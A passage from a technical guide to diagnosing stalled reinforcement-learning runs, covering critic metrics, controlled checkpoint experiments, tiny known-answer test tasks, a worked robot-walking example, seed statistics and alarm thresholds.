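$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(G - V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)},$$

where $G$ is the return the agent received and $V$ is the critic's estimate. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. But a critic that overestimates every state by 59 also scores 1, because a constant error has no variance, so compare the average estimate with the average return as well. A low score does not always mean a bad critic either. If every episode starts in the same state and 40 percent succeed, the best possible estimate for that state is 0.4, and its explained variance there is 0.

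### How far to trust a list of symptoms

Most advice on diagnosing stalled runs comes from experience. PyTorch's guide gives a reason for each recommendation but no experiments. Verma's index pairs each symptom with a first check. If the reward stays at zero, for example, the first check is to look at the spread of rewards within groups and at the program that extracts answers. The index draws on Verma's own runs, many of which changed several settings at once.

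Verma also concludes that the algorithm is rarely the cause, and lists six things to rule out before tuning it: the data, the reward, the evaluation, the links between software packages, the hardware and the configuration. Checking these first is sensible because most of the checks are quick. The claim that the algorithm is rarely the cause is less convincing, since Verma's own fixes included two changes to the algorithm, Clip-Cov and GSPO.

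*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few experiments on diagnosis. RLExplorer monitors a training run and warns of likely faults. On 11 broken programs from Stack Overflow, it identified 10 of 12 known faults. The two it missed were a wrongly calculated discounted return and a missing activation function.

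In a test of RLExplorer, 15 practitioners tried to explain five faults that had been put into a small DQN program, with their locations marked. In 15 minutes without RLExplorer, they diagnosed an average of 0.87 faults, and six of them diagnosed none. In a further 10 minutes with it, they diagnosed an average of 3.13.

The gain is large, but everyone worked without the tool first, so they already knew the program by the time they used the tool. The faults were also of kinds that RLExplorer was built to detect. Bouchoucha and colleagues could not measure the false-alarm rate on the Stack Overflow programs because nobody had listed every fault in them. They also acknowledge that one symptom, such as fluctuating entropy, can have many causes. The experiment therefore supports automatic checks for coding mistakes in small programs, but it doesn't show that such checks can explain why a correctly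 written agent stalls on a long task.

### Testing a cause by changing it

A dashboard shows which measures changed together, but not which change caused another. If entropy and learning both declined at step 300, the agent may have stopped learning because its actions became less varied, or it may have settled on one behaviour because a penalty made every alternative score worse. More logging of the same run may never show which explanation is right. In simulation, an engineer can test an explanation by loading the same checkpoint twice, changing one setting in one copy and training both.

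The unchanged copy matters because new random samples alone can sometimes end a stall. Tai and colleagues could not rule this out with their single restart.

An investigator can test competing explanations for a stall by deciding in advance what each one predicts. *FARL* (2026), a system that automates the design of reinforcement-learning tasks, requires the language model that diagnoses its failed runs to do this. In its example, a robot touches an object but rarely moves it towards the target. The robot may earn reward for approaching the object even if it doesn't keep hold of it. If so, a new reward should make the robot hold on for longer. Or the observations may make the target's position hard to learn, and then better observations should produce more movement towards the target.

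Planning is even more important when each run takes a night. *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* describes a week of overnight runs that each tested one guess without solving the problem. It reports that running fewer experiments and thinking longer about possible causes beforehand was more productive.

Several changes are particularly useful:

- **Reset the action spread.** If a narrow bell curve is holding the robot back, a wider one should lead to new and better behaviour. Turn the randomness off when testing, since wider actions lower the score at first even if the robot is learning.
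- **Reinitialise a layer.** If the network has lost plasticity, fresh weights may let it learn again. But they also erase skills and make behaviour more random, so an improvement could have another cause. A failure is inconclusive too, since Juliani and Ash found that replacing only the final layer did not cure plasticity loss.
- **Start near the goal.** An agent that succeeds from ten steps away but never from the beginning has trouble reaching the end or assigning credit. One that fails from ten steps away can't yet do the final part.
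- **Remove one penalty.** If the agent then attempts the task, the penalty was discouraging it. Restoring the penalty once the agent is skilled then separates a trap from a bad reward.

Retraining the critic on fixed data can separate several causes of a stall. An engineer freezes the policy, collects rollouts and sets some aside for testing, then trains the existing critic and a new one on the rest to predict the recorded returns. If both do well on the test rollouts, the original problem was probably lag or bootstrapping, because the network can learn the values when the targets are fixed. If only the new critic does well, the old one has probably lost plasticity. If neither does, the observations may lack something important, or the returns may be mostly random.

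Engineers can also test a trained network by changing its internals. *Understanding RL Vision* examined an agent that plays CoinRun and identified internal features that respond to particular objects. Editing the weights to blind the agent to a hazard tests whether those features control how it avoids that hazard, which visualizing their activity can't establish.

All these tests start from an agent that is already stuck, so they show what keeps it stuck, which may differ from what caused the stall. For example, a high learning rate may have narrowed the action spread hundreds of updates earlier, and lowering the rate now would not widen the spread again. Confirming how the stall began requires a new run from the start.

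### Tiny tasks with known answers

A tiny task with a known answer is often the quickest way to test training code for a suspected fault. In *Gym debugging enviroments from Andy Jones's blog*, the programmer tsvikas quotes Jones's warning that the usual practice tasks give at best a noisy indication of whether the code works. If an agent fails to balance a pole, the fault could be almost anywhere, but smaller tasks can test one part at a time.

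AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning* provides a series of these tasks, and each adds one requirement:

| What the task contains | What the agent must learn | Where to look if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One observation and a constant reward of 1 | The value is 1 | The critic's loss |
| A reward that depends on the observation | A different value for each observation | The critic's learning |
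| A delayed reward | The discounted value | The discounting |
| One observation, with a reward that depends on the action | The better action | The policy's loss or updates |
| A reward that depends on observation and action | The right action for each observation | How the parts work together |

If an agent passes the three value tasks but can't learn the better action for a single observation, the fault is probably in the policy update.

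AgileRL has a similar series of tasks for language models. The model must first produce a fixed digit, then a digit calculated from one digit in the prompt, then a digit calculated from two digits in the prompt. In the last task, it moves along a line toward a target over several turns. The target appears only in the first observation, so the model has to remember it.

The digit tasks give a reward of 1 if the correct digit appears anywhere in the model's answer, so a model that always writes "123" earns full reward whenever the correct digit is 1, 2 or 3. Some of AgileRL's scripts also measure exact matches, which shows when a model is exploiting this loophole. Anyone who uses these tasks should do the same.

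Researchers can also use tiny tasks to test an explanation for a stall. Freire and colleagues studied a method that learns its reward from comparisons between pairs of attempts. Its results varied widely between seeds, and they suspected this was because the attempts were too similar. When the agent reaches a good but unfamiliar state, the learned reward there is essentially a guess, and probably lower than the reward for a familiar, moderately good state. Training then teaches the agent to avoid the new state, so the method never gets the comparisons that would correct the guess.

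The three changes tested were a slower policy update, occasional random actions and a novelty bonus. In one test, the agent had to choose correctly between two options ten times in a row, which a random agent manages once in 1,024 attempts. All three changes raised the return on this test, as the explanation predicted. The novelty bonus did poorly on two tasks with many possible states, perhaps because the agent explored too much. On a single large benchmark, the bonus's gain and loss could have cancelled out.

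Errors in credit assignment and value estimates grow with the number of steps, so an agent that learns a tiny task may still fail on a long one. It helps to lengthen the same task from 5 steps to 50 to 500 and note where learning first fails.

### A worked diagnosis

This invented run shows how the diagnostic steps fit together. A simulated robot must walk to a target 100 steps away. It gains 0.05 reward for each step closer and loses 0.05 for each step further away. It also loses 0.1 on every step. It gains 10 for reaching the target and loses 5 for falling, which ends the episode.

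A robot's average return rises from −8.0 to −5.2 over the first 200 PPO updates, then stays there for another 800. By then, the spread of the robot's actions has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.2, and 30 percent of the policy network's units are dormant. Exploration collapse and plasticity loss both look like plausible causes.

The engineer starts with the environment and compares four policies:

| Policy | What happens | Average return |
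|---|---|---|
| Random | Falls after about 30 steps | −8.0 |
| Idle | Falls after about 12 steps | −6.2 |
| Trained | Falls after about 4 steps | −5.2 |
| Scripted | Arrives in 90 percent of episodes, otherwise falls near the target | 3.5 |

The script uses the same observations and commands as the robot, so a much better policy is available and the robot has stalled. Recordings show the robot diving forwards immediately. The separate reward plots show that, of the 2.8 points by which the return rose early on, 2.6 came from incurring fewer step penalties and only 0.2 from moving towards the target.

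This suggests a third explanation. For a robot that is going to fall anyway, each extra step forwards gains 0.05 and costs 0.1, so walking further before a fall lowers the return. If the robot walks nearly to the target and then arrives with probability $p$, it earns on average

$$5p - 10(1-p) = -10 + 15p,$$

which beats diving only when $p$ is above 0.32.

The engineer trains each version from a copy of the final checkpoint for 300 more updates, using five seeds. A seed counts as successful if the robot arrives in more than half of its test episodes.

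| Change to the copy | Successful seeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 5 |
| Action spread reset to 1.0 | 0 of 5 |
| Last hidden layer reinitialised | 0 of 5 |
| Step penalty removed | 2 of 5 |
| Step penalty removed and spread reset | 5 of 5 |

With the wider spread alone, the robot tries new movements for a while and then goes back to diving. Removing the penalty as well raises the number of successes from zero to five. If the penalty made no difference, chance would put all five successes in that group only once in 252 times. The robots that learned to walk still had their old network weights, so plasticity loss did not cause their stall. It is less certain that the wider spread helped, because chance alone would produce a split as uneven as two successes without it and five with it about 8 percent of the time.

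The engineer then restores the step penalty for the five walking robots and continues training. They keep walking, arrive in 92 percent of episodes and earn 3.8 on average. So the penalty had caused robots to get stuck on diving early in training, even though diving was not the best policy.

Finally, the engineer trains ten new robots from the start. Five receive the penalty only after they can walk, and all of them learn the task. The other five have the penalty throughout and learn to dive. This confirms that the early penalty caused the stall.

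### Seeds, checkpoints and alarms

A few seeds can support a conclusion only when the difference between settings is large. If two settings have three seeds each, three of the six runs succeed, and the setting makes no difference, all three successes will fall under a given setting 5 percent of the time. Verma treats three seeds as a minimum, but not as enough to establish a gain of 2 or 3 percentage points.

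One of Verma's own corrections shows why. On a test of 30 mathematics problems, a model trained in a 16-bit number format appeared to beat a 4-bit version by 6.7 points, a difference of two problems. Over four seeds, the 4-bit version was ahead by 2.5 points, also too little to matter. Repeated tests of one trained model measure only the noise in testing, so measuring the noise in training requires training the model again.

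Tests that start from a checkpoint need one saved before the trouble began. Verma reports that warning signs usually appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. Saving every 25 steps and keeping the last ten copies would cover that period, whereas the latest copy alone might contain only the damaged agent. Each copy should include the critic, the optimiser's running averages and any statistics used to rescale observations, because restoring the policy without them changes several parts of the run at once. Verma also records the software versions, seeds, prompt format and scoring program so that later differences in results can be traced.

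It's better to set alarms before the run, because afterwards it's easy to choose a threshold that would have caught the failure. For language models, Verma suggests an alarm when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, and another when the divergence from the original model exceeds about 0.5. walkinglabs recommends stopping an update when the divergence from the previous policy exceeds twice its target, and reducing the learning rate or the number of passes over each batch when PPO clips more than 40 percent of samples.

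These numbers don't carry over to every agent. For a robot's bell-curve policy, the entropy per joint is

$$\ln\sigma + 1.42,$$

which drops below 0.10 once $\sigma$ is less than 0.27 and can even be negative. A robot that needs precise movements could set off the language-model alarm while learning normally. Logs from earlier successful runs are a better basis for thresholds.

Sensitive alarms on many measures soon produce too many false alarms to be useful. If each of five measures has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm at every check, 100 checks will produce about five false alarms. Verma's stopping rule therefore combines several signs. If only entropy is low, the rule is to save a checkpoint and look more closely. The run stops if entropy is low, rewards within groups hardly differ and the held-out score has stopped improving. It stops immediately if a calculation produces an invalid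 number or the importance ratios become extreme.

Waiting for several signs is risky when a run collapses quickly, as in the two software-repair runs that Verma lost within about 30 steps. A ten-step wait could use up much of the time to act, so it makes sense to save a checkpoint at the first warning, even if training continues.
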